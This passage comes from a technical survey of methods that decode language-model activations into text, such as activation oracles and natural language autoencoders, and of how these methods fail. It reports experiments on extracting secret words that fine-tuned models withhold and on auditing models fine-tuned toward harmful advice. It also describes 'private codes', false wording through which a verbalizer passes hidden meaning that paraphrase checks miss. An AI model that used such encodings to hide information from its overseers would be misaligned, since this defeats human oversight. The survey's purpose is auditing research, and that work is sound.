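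AVPO is also designed only to recover the input. Its training rewards agreement with the original text, so an inverter would earn no reward for reporting a conclusion that the target model had reached but not written down. In Bersia and Gaintseva's same-text condition, a perfect inverter would return "I understand." and leave out the secret word.

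## Experiments that give the two models different knowledge

When a decoder and its target model have learned the same facts, a correct readout could come from either model's knowledge. Researchers can separate the two sources by training one model on facts the other has never seen. Suppose the target model has learned that a man named Mohammad Aziz comes from France, while the decoder has learned nothing about him and its prior links his name to Pakistan. The decoder receives the target model's activations over his name and a question about his country. Apart from a lucky guess, "France" would have to come from the activations, while "Pakistan" would suggest that the decoder recovered only the name and relied on its prior for the country.

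In this design, researchers train the target model on scrambled facts and leave the decoder's knowledge intact, which exposes stored decoder knowledge that random-label controls miss. They can also do the reverse and teach facts only to the decoder. If those facts appear in the readouts, the target model can't have supplied them.

### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to run both tests. It describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the target model on these texts. They then gave the target model "My name is" followed by a person's name, and passed its activations to a verbalizer that was trained with LatentQA's method and had not been trained on any of the biographies.

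The dataset has three versions. In the stereotyped version, the facts fit what a name suggests, so Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, the same facts are reassigned among the people, so Aziz is a skier from France. In the invented version, both the names and the facts are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

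The table gives accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, with the text baseline in the text-only column. For the shuffled version, it gives two accuracies for the verbalizer's answers, one measured against the facts the target model had learned and one against the original stereotypes.

| Question | Stereotyped: text only | Stereotyped: verbalizer | Shuffled: target's facts | Shuffled: original stereotypes | Invented: verbalizer |
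|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The results for country are the clearest. The verbalizer named the right country for 72% of the stereotyped people and 3% of the shuffled ones. For the shuffled people, 94% of its answers matched the country that the name suggests, so it evidently recovered the names very well from the activations and then answered from its prior.

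A verbalizer can beat a weak text baseline by a wide margin while reporting only stereotypes. On stereotyped countries, the verbalizer scored twice as high as the text baseline with Llama, and 1.00 against 0.03 with Ministral 8B. But Ministral's verbalizer fell to 0.01 on the shuffled people. Without the shuffled version, the verbalizer's lead would have looked like evidence of privileged information. The text baseline did badly mostly because the ordinary model refused to answer or exceeded its 20-token limit.

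Oddly, the verbalizer matched the stereotyped countries more often when the target model had learned different countries (0.94) than when it had learned the stereotyped ones (0.72). If only the names mattered, the two scores should be about equal. Fine-tuning may have changed the format of the activations differently in the two models, so smaller gaps between fine-tuned models deserve some caution.

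The zeros on the invented version are harder to interpret. The target model knew these facts, since it correctly completed between 50% and 92% of sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", depending on the question. Li and colleagues suggest that verbalizers may be limited to their own world knowledge. But the task is much harder than the shuffled one. To answer "Veloria", the verbalizer would have to spell out a name it has never encountered, which it might be unable to do even if the activation identified the country.

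### Facts that only the verbalizer knows

For the reverse test, Li and colleagues enlarged the invented world to 200 people and cut the possible answers to ten or fewer per question. They trained a model on the biographies of 160 of these people, turned it into a verbalizer, and gave it the activations of two target models. One had been trained on the facts about all 200 people, and the questions concerned the 40 whom the verbalizer hadn't been trained on. The other was an ordinary Llama that hadn't been trained on the invented world.

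| Question | Verbalizer model's own recall | Verbalizer, target knows the facts | Linear probe, target knows the facts | Verbalizer, target knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

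The last column shows the reverse test. Li and colleagues argue that a verbalizer that faithfully translated the ordinary Llama's activations would score zero, because Llama lacks these facts. The verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and they conclude that its answers came from its own knowledge.

The result shows that the verbalizer answers even when there is nothing to report. But zero is the wrong baseline for deciding where the answers came from. A verbalizer that had learned only the list of ten countries and named one at random would be right 10% of the time, and it could do better if some answers were more common than others. The 0.12 for countries is therefore barely above guessing, as expected given that the verbalizer's underlying model could recall only 14% of the countries. The 0.45 for food probably reflects facts the verbalizer had learned, unless one food was very common.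 Still, if it had recovered every name and answered from memory, it should have scored about 0.93. Testing it on activations over names that neither model had learned would be a useful additional control, because it would measure the guessing rate directly.

Comparing the two verbalizer columns is more informative. The verbalizer averaged 0.24 when the target model had learned the facts and 0.27 when it hadn't, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. The comparison is rough, because the verbalizer itself had learned about the people in the 0.27 test but not those in the 0.24 test. Still, the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that the 0.24 came mainly from the target model.

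That doesn't establish that the verbalizer overlooked facts in the activations. The linear probe, which read the activation at the last token of each name, averaged 0.25, about the same as the verbalizer. The facts may have been missing from that activation or hard to find in it. The target model itself recalled only 20% of the countries in this version, and retrieving someone's favourite board game is of little use while it processes "My name is". The probe was also trained on only 160 people, with more than 4,000 numbers per activation, and each score rests on 40 test people. Guessing would get about four of the 40 right, while the probe got seven right on countries and fifteen on food. To show that a verbalizer misses facts, researchers need a case where a probe clearly succeeds and the verbalizer fails, as in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments with secret words.

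Patchscopes scored higher in the reverse test, between 0.24 and 0.50, but these figures are nearly meaningless because it gets credit if the answer from any of the 32 layers is right. When there are ten possible answers, five different guesses include the right one half of the time. Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the shuffled people, where Patchscopes had scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. They asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without any activations, and it scored 0.19 on both by the same rule.

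### Oracles that read fine-tuned models

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Karvonen and colleagues describe more encouraging results from a similar design using activation oracles. They trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then used it to read activations from copies that had been fine-tuned to learn something new. They report that the oracles recovered biographical facts, secret words and harmful tendencies, though the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

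For the biographical facts, they built their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. The oracle received all the activations over "My name is" and the name, and answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" Averaged over three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy of the model to about 14% for a fully trained oracle. Most answers were correct for only three to five of the 100 people, so a decoder that always gave the same answer would score roughly 3–5%. The oracles therefore seem to have obtained some facts from the activations, since those few words didn't contain the facts and shuffling had made stereotypes useless for guessing them.

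Fourteen percent is still low, and the target models' knowledge was fragile. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama and Qwen, the oracle did better than the target model on the yes-or-no questions. This suggests that an activation can contain a fact that an oracle can extract but the target model fails to use in its own answer. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model, answered 35% of the open questions correctly. More varied training data made no clear difference to that score, and Karvonen and colleagues can't tell whether it was higher because this model stored the facts differently or because the oracle was trained differently.

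The secret-word test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, another small open model, each fine-tuned to play the guessing game with a different word. The user demanded the word and the copy declined. When the oracle read activations over the whole demand, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues, who created these models, reported the 4% figure. Random guessing from the list of 20 words would be right 5% of the time, but the oracle didn't have the list.

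Two other tests from the same suite are less conclusive about fine-tuned knowledge. In one, a fine-tuned model behaves as though the user were male or female and denies knowing which. The oracle gave the correct gender 97% of the time, but there are only two possible answers. In the other, the model has learned to decode and follow a secret instruction encoded in the prompt. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals. But the encoded instruction was in the input text, so an oracle that recovered that text could in principle decode it without relying on the target model. Anthropic notes that ordinary prompting did better than the oracle on this test because it could get the target model to reveal the secret.

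The evidence on harmful tendencies is the weakest. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. They asked both the original and the fine-tuned model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. A separate language model, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. Its hypotheses scored about 2 out of 5, the same as the best earlier method.

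A score of 2 can mean that the hypothesis roughly named the topic, such as finance, but not the fact that the advice was harmful. Karvonen and colleagues note that higher scores may have been impossible, since only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic. Even so, recognizing that a model was trained on finance is a much weaker result than recognizing that it was trained to give dangerous advice.

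### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The closest comparison is on shuffled biographies, where Li and colleagues' verbalizer averaged 3.5% over the six questions and Karvonen and colleagues' oracles averaged about 14%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

Training data is the difference Karvonen and colleagues studied most directly. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions, as Li and colleagues' verbalizer was, did poorly on Qwen3-8B for both biographies and secret words. Adding classification questions helped, and adding the task of predicting neighbouring text helped more. The benefit didn't come only from having more examples, because when they compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each, the one that included this task did better on most tests.

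But training data can't explain everything, because the number of activations sometimes matters just as much. On Gemma's secret words, an oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with a single activation, taken where the assistant's reply begins. For the other tests, including biographies, Karvonen and colleagues found that the whole prompt worked better. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which of the two gives the right answer.

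Li and colleagues also averaged their scores over the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers, whereas Karvonen and colleagues read the middle layer and got much worse results from the first tenth of the network. The model may not have retrieved facts about a person by the early layers, so including them would lower the average.

The questions also differed. Li and colleagues used sentence fragments such as "The favorite food of x", while Karvonen and colleagues asked complete questions. This may matter because, in a separate experiment on their six fact-extraction tasks, Li and colleagues found that minor rewording could cut accuracy on one task by up to 60%. Differences in scoring probably matter less. Both groups searched the readout for the correct answer, but Karvonen and colleagues also accepted alternative names for about ten answers, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".

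For secret words, the kind of fact probably matters more than any of these choices. Each copy of Gemma learned one secret, which was relevant to every game it played in training. Li and colleagues' target model learned 432 facts about 72 people and had to retrieve the right one from a name alone. Fine-tuning on a single word may leave a trace in nearly all of a model's activations, as Bersia and Gaintseva's probes on off-topic conversations suggested. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit such traces by making 90% of the training data ordinary conversation, but each copy still had only one secret. They acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in many more ways than this narrow fine-tuning does.

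The two sets of results show that a verbalizer can report facts that only the target model has learned, but that the same kind of verbalizer will substitute a stereotype when it fails to find them. A user cannot distinguish the two cases from a single readout, and so would need some other indication of when to trust it.

### Confidence scores for oracles

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to attach a confidence score to an oracle's answer. They used the secret-word task on four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each method on 6,000 samples per oracle, combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than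 5% of the time.

They measured two properties of each confidence score. A score is *well calibrated* if it matches how often the answer is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure the *calibration error*, they sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also computed the AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the range over the four oracles.

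| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement over 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the generated answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

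Torrielli and colleagues got the best results on every oracle by computing the probability it gave to each of the 20 candidate words and choosing the most probable one. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised accuracy from 22% with free text to 59%. Almost all wrong free-text answers were words outside the list, such as "secret", "password" or "yes", which the oracle often copied from its own question. When the researchers scored the candidates for those same samples, the right word came first in a third to a half of them. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contained the right word, it came first about a quarter of the time. So the oracle had often extracted information about the word that never appeared in its answer.

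This method requires a list that contains the right answer. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list, and the next best option is to sample many answers to the same question and count how often the most common one appears. *Building Better Activation Oracles* uses this agreement as a filter. It reports that on another secret-word test, 46.6% of all answers were right. Among items where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of answers were right, but only 19.4% of items met that threshold.

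The confidence that the oracle stated was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On one Qwen model, it gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement method gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. Across all samples for that model, the stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers. But the oracle's probabilities contained some information about whether it was right. When Torrielli and colleagues had it choose from five labels, from "very low" to "very high", the most likely label was almost always "very high", but the probability of that label tended to be higher for correct answers. The yes-or-no questions about sycophancy showed the same pattern.

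### Calibration without evidence from the activation

A confidence score can have a low calibration error without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. On Gemma 2 9B, the oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 21.7% of the time, which gives a calibration error of 0.783. If it had written "22" every time, the error would have been close to zero, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.5. Torrielli and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

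A decoder that answers from an accurate prior is also calibrated. For example, if the most famous of four kings is the correct answer 70% of the time, a decoder that always names him with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

A prior can also produce a good AUROC. Suppose half of the texts are about one dynasty, whose most famous king is the answer 90% of the time, and half are about another, whose most famous king is the answer 40% of the time. The activation encodes only which dynasty the text is about. If the decoder always names that dynasty's most famous king and reports those rates as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.77, because most of its correct answers come from the dynasty where it is more confident. These figures are within the range that the agreement method achieved on secret words, but here all the decoder's information about the individual kings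 came from its prior.

The secret-word task rules out this explanation for the oracles' scores, because each of the 20 words is the answer equally often and the text never contains it. Most questions that people want to ask a verbalizer lack these controls. Sampling doesn't rule out the explanation either, because agreement between samples measures how strongly the decoder favours an answer, whatever the reason. Torrielli and colleagues changed the agreement method's calibration by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. On Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.06, while accuracy fell slightly and the activations stayed the same.

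PersonaQA shows how this could mislead an auditor. A verbalizer that recovers the name Mohammad Aziz and answers from its prior would probably output "Pakistan" in nearly all of 20 samples, whichever facts the target model had learned. Its confidence would look well calibrated on the stereotyped people and be badly wrong on the shuffled ones. Tuning the confidence on ordinary models wouldn't correct this, because the error arises only when the target model's knowledge differs from the verbalizer's prior. Scoring a list of candidates has a related weakness. The probabilities add up to 1 over the list even if the target model has no secret, so the method always picks a word. An auditor can check for this by also running the method on the original model and seeing which word it picks and with what probability.

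## Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation from it

A confidence score measures how strongly a verbalizer favours an answer, but that preference may come only from the verbalizer's prior. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) instead test the verbalizer's text with a second network, the *reconstructor*, which predicts the activation from that text alone. If the prediction is close to the original activation, the text must contain information about it.

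Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbalizer receives no question, so the wording of a question can't reveal the answer. But the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, with all of its stored knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't encode.

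### How an NLA learns

The verbalizer's prompt is a fixed request for a description in four or five short snippets, with one activation inserted in place of a special token. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned affine map converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

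Let h be the original activation, z the verbalizer's description of it and ĥ(z) the activation rebuilt from that description. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

All activations are first rescaled to length 1, so only their direction counts. The usual reconstruction score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

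Here h̄ is the average activation over a large set of texts. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.50 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.70.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a *warm start*. They cut off snippets of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features of each snippet that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. After the warm start, the FVE is usually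 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude sees only the text in this step, so its answers are guesses about what a model would be thinking. The verbalizer learns to write in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and must introduce unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer, which samples descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier writing style. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, this stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

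The reward does not require the description to be true. Suppose a verbalizer recognises which of the four kings an activation concerns, but writes "the second king" for the first and "the first king" for the second. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions and learns to undo the swap. The rebuilt activations are then as good as they would be with the correct names, although every statement about those two kings is false. The warm start makes such a swap less likely, since both networks begin with ordinary English, but the reward would not correct it.

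The reward only weakly constrains the text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### How often the descriptions are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split the descriptions into claims and checked each one against the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the text, as we would expect if the verbalizer read the topic from the activation and filled in the details from its prior.

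Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims from the description one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both differences were noisy, so the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

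The researchers also described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had appeared in earlier ones. In practice, they trust themes and repeated claims more than isolated details. But the ten descriptions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share most of their context. Agreement may also reflect only the verbalizer's prior, as with repeated samples from an oracle.

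The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout reinforcement learning, even as the FVE rose. This is surprising if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, because further training should then favour true claims. The advantage may be too small or too inconsistent to change what the verbalizer writes.

The descriptions did become more informative by other measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, and scores on all of them improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of these tests. The tests can therefore compare NLAs, but they can't show that an NLA conveys privileged information.

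Improving the reconstruction score also didn't reliably make a verbalizer better at reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from four stages of NLA training and trained them to answer questions. All four beat an oracle without any NLA training, but the one with only the warm start sometimes beat those that had also been through reinforcement learning.

### Starting from false descriptions

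If reconstruction favoured true descriptions, an NLA should recover from a bad warm start. Denamganaï cites an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one version, the researchers added the same sentence to every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The researchers attribute this to the length limit on descriptions, since a sentence that never changes uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

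In another version, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions in a way that would be hard to remove. One description compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, two in a thousand mentioned it, and one of these was about Carthage College. None expressed affection for the city.

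These results are encouraging, but neither addition was useful for reconstruction. The more important test used descriptions that were false but related to the text. The researchers told Claude to make every statement false, then trained an NLA on the results. Another Claude model then judged how many of the final claims were plausible, meaning true of the text the target model had read.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
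|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the ordinary NLA in reconstruction, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more truthful and the ordinary NLA's claims much less truthful. A user who compared only the final FVEs would think the two NLAs were about equally good.

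One of the researchers' two explanations is that a few true fragments are enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. The last paragraph of a description, which covers the final token, also affects the reconstruction far more than the others do. An NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

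The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about cookery and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood, as it would with the swapped kings. The experiment with the last paragraph supports the idea that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from systematic falsehoods.

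These NLAs were much less truthful than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were rated plausible, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details, even though its FVE was only 0.61. FVEs for different target models aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth. The fall from 21% to 7.6% also conflicts with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed. Model size, the amount of training data or the judge's standards might explain the difference. Denamganaï notes that the experiment doesn't examine whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility.

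### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures how much a reconstruction depends on each claim. The starting point is the cosine between the rebuilt and original activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Dingeto subtracts a floor, the average cosine between rebuilt activations and unrelated originals, and rescales the result:

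r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score r is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A language model then rewrites the description z so that a single claim c becomes false or different, while everything else stays the same. If z′ is the altered description, the claim's contribution is

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

A claim is *grounded* if Δr(c) is larger than a chosen threshold. For example, if changing "Vienna" to "Prague" lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.80, the claim about Vienna is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05. A grounded claim can still be false, because Δr(c) measures only how much the claim affects the reconstruction.

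This works only if the edits are precise. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding words, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The model used for the main results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims by a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, yet only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

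The true share is probably higher than 2.1%, because the test misses some claims that reflect real content. In a control that used topics known to be in the activation, it detected only 28%. If it detected specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but topics and specific facts may not be equally hard to detect. The test can also miss a claim when the description repeats the same information, because changing one copy may make little difference to the rebuilt activation.

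What the reconstructor mostly uses is the general meaning. Dingeto altered whole descriptions in several ways and measured what was left of the score.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

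Dingeto trained linear probes on single activations and found that, after correcting for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. Dingeto concludes that the specific facts were largely missing from the activations. A probe can also fail because it is too weak, but if the conclusion is right, the verbalizer must have made up the missing details or inferred them from the subject.

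Choosing among several descriptions hardly helped. When a language model picked the most truthful of five samples, the share of false claims fell only from about 75% to 69%. Dingeto also tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward, but only by changing the form of the verbalizer's sentences, and the share of grounded claims didn't measurably change.

### False wording that the reconstructor understands

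In the released NLA, most false details seem to have little effect on reconstruction. Dingeto also found that reconstruction can depend on false claims, but finding this required an artificial setting where the content of every activation is known exactly.

Dingeto trained small transformers on 120,000 short stories made from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the first three slots and before the last two, so it can't contain the activity or the ending. The NLA still fills in all five every time. The table shows one story's description, which scored 0.94.

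| Slot | Story | Description | Fall in score when the claim is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends heavily on three false claims and hardly at all on the name, the only true one. "Market" evidently works as a signal that the reconstructor has learned to decode. The activity is an especially clear case because the activation contains no information about it, so the verbalizer can use that slot to transmit something else. Dingeto calls such wording a *private code*. Codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs, even though the NLAs were first trained on correct descriptions.

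Dingeto tested whether the codes were private by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reading descriptions.

The result was similar for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Of the words its NLA produced, 48% were grounded but only 6% were true.

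### Why other tests found no private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in their own NLAs and found little evidence. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information.

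Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion about a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by having an outside model rewrite 60 descriptions. Denamganaï compared how far each rewrite moved the rebuilt activation with how far a description of a different conversation would move it. The median rewrite moved it only 2.1% as far, but about 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and Denamganaï could not identify these by reading them.

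These results conflict with Dingeto's less than they seem to, because paraphrasing can only reveal codes that depend on the exact wording rather than the meaning. If "market" has come to stand for a forest, a good paraphrase or French translation will still mention a market, so the code survives. To detect it, a researcher has to check whether the description is true or give it to an independent reconstructor.

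The scale of the experiments also matters. Each story in Dingeto's template has one of only 12 places, so a reconstructor can easily learn a new meaning for each. Large NLAs learn from varied text, where using words in their ordinary sense is probably simpler than developing a new vocabulary.

A test with swapped reconstructors suggests that released NLAs fall somewhere in between. According to Denamganaï, Anurin gave descriptions from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Other readers therefore seem able to use most of the content. Some of the improvement may depend on conventions shared by a verbalizer and its own reconstructor, though differences between the two target models could also explain part of the loss.

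The effect of word order is harder to interpret. In Denamganaï's experiment, shuffling the words of a description damaged the reconstruction about seven times as much as the median rewrite did, and Denamganaï infers from this that any shared convention concerns word order. But shuffling also makes English text much harder to understand, so a reconstructor with no private conventions would do worse too.

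### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy changes the target model instead of the NLA. The method, *RECAP* (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds small linear classifiers to the target model during its training. They read an activation and predict content that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as the place and object in a story. The model then minimises

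total loss = language-modelling loss + w × the classifiers' loss

The weight w sets how much readability matters compared with predicting text. The classifiers can succeed only if the chosen content is easy to extract, so training pushes the model to store it that way. Dingeto then discards these classifiers and tests the model with new probes, in case the originals had come to rely on an encoding that other probes can't read.

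On the artificial stories, new probes decoded all of the chosen content correctly. New NLAs described it almost perfectly under both their own reconstructor and an independent one, and no private codes appeared, but language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The results on Pythia-160M were more mixed. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model so that its activations kept a readable record of whether each word was in the recent text. New probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, against 0.77 to 0.80 for the ordinary model, and the increase in language-modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The words the NLA named were correct 44% to 46% of the time, a large improvement on 6% without RECAP, but more than half were still wrong even though a probe could read the answer from the same activation. False claims that affected the reconstruction became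 only somewhat less common.

Poor extractability was thus not the only cause of the false claims. Dingeto recommends treating the verbalizer's text as proposals and checking them with a probe. On the artificial stories without RECAP, every claim that this check flagged was false. But it caught only 27 of 733 false claims about content that the activation could have held, because the probes' predictions were usually too uncertain to contradict the verbalizer.

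RECAP has limited use for finding out what an existing model is thinking. A developer must apply it during training, which changes the model, and must choose beforehand which content to make readable. This loses the main attraction of NLAs, that they might reveal something nobody thought to ask about. The benefit also fades if training continues without the classifiers. In Pythia, most of it disappeared within 250 steps. Dingeto also found that changing the activation barely affected the model's behaviour, so RECAP can make content readable even if the model makes little use of it.

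### Identifying an activation and describing it

An NLA's descriptions very reliably identify the activation they came from. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), generated a description for each of 1,000 activations and rebuilt an activation from each description. The original was the closest match to the rebuilt activation 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the descriptions can't be generic. But Chalnev cautions that the result mostly confirms that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

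In Denamganaï's experiment, the reconstructor always scored an activation's own description above descriptions of other activations, but scored it above a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. In one case, the false version replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a description about trademark compliance. To make the comparison fair, Denamganaï kept at least 96% of the original words and used only versions that a language-model judge confirmed had changed in meaning.

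When matching a description to one of 40 activations, the reconstructor succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% with the altered ones. It could evidently still interpret the altered text, and the false claim made almost no difference.

Simple geometry explains why. The activation rebuilt from an original description typically misses the true one by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is accurate enough for small angles, the new error is

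√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

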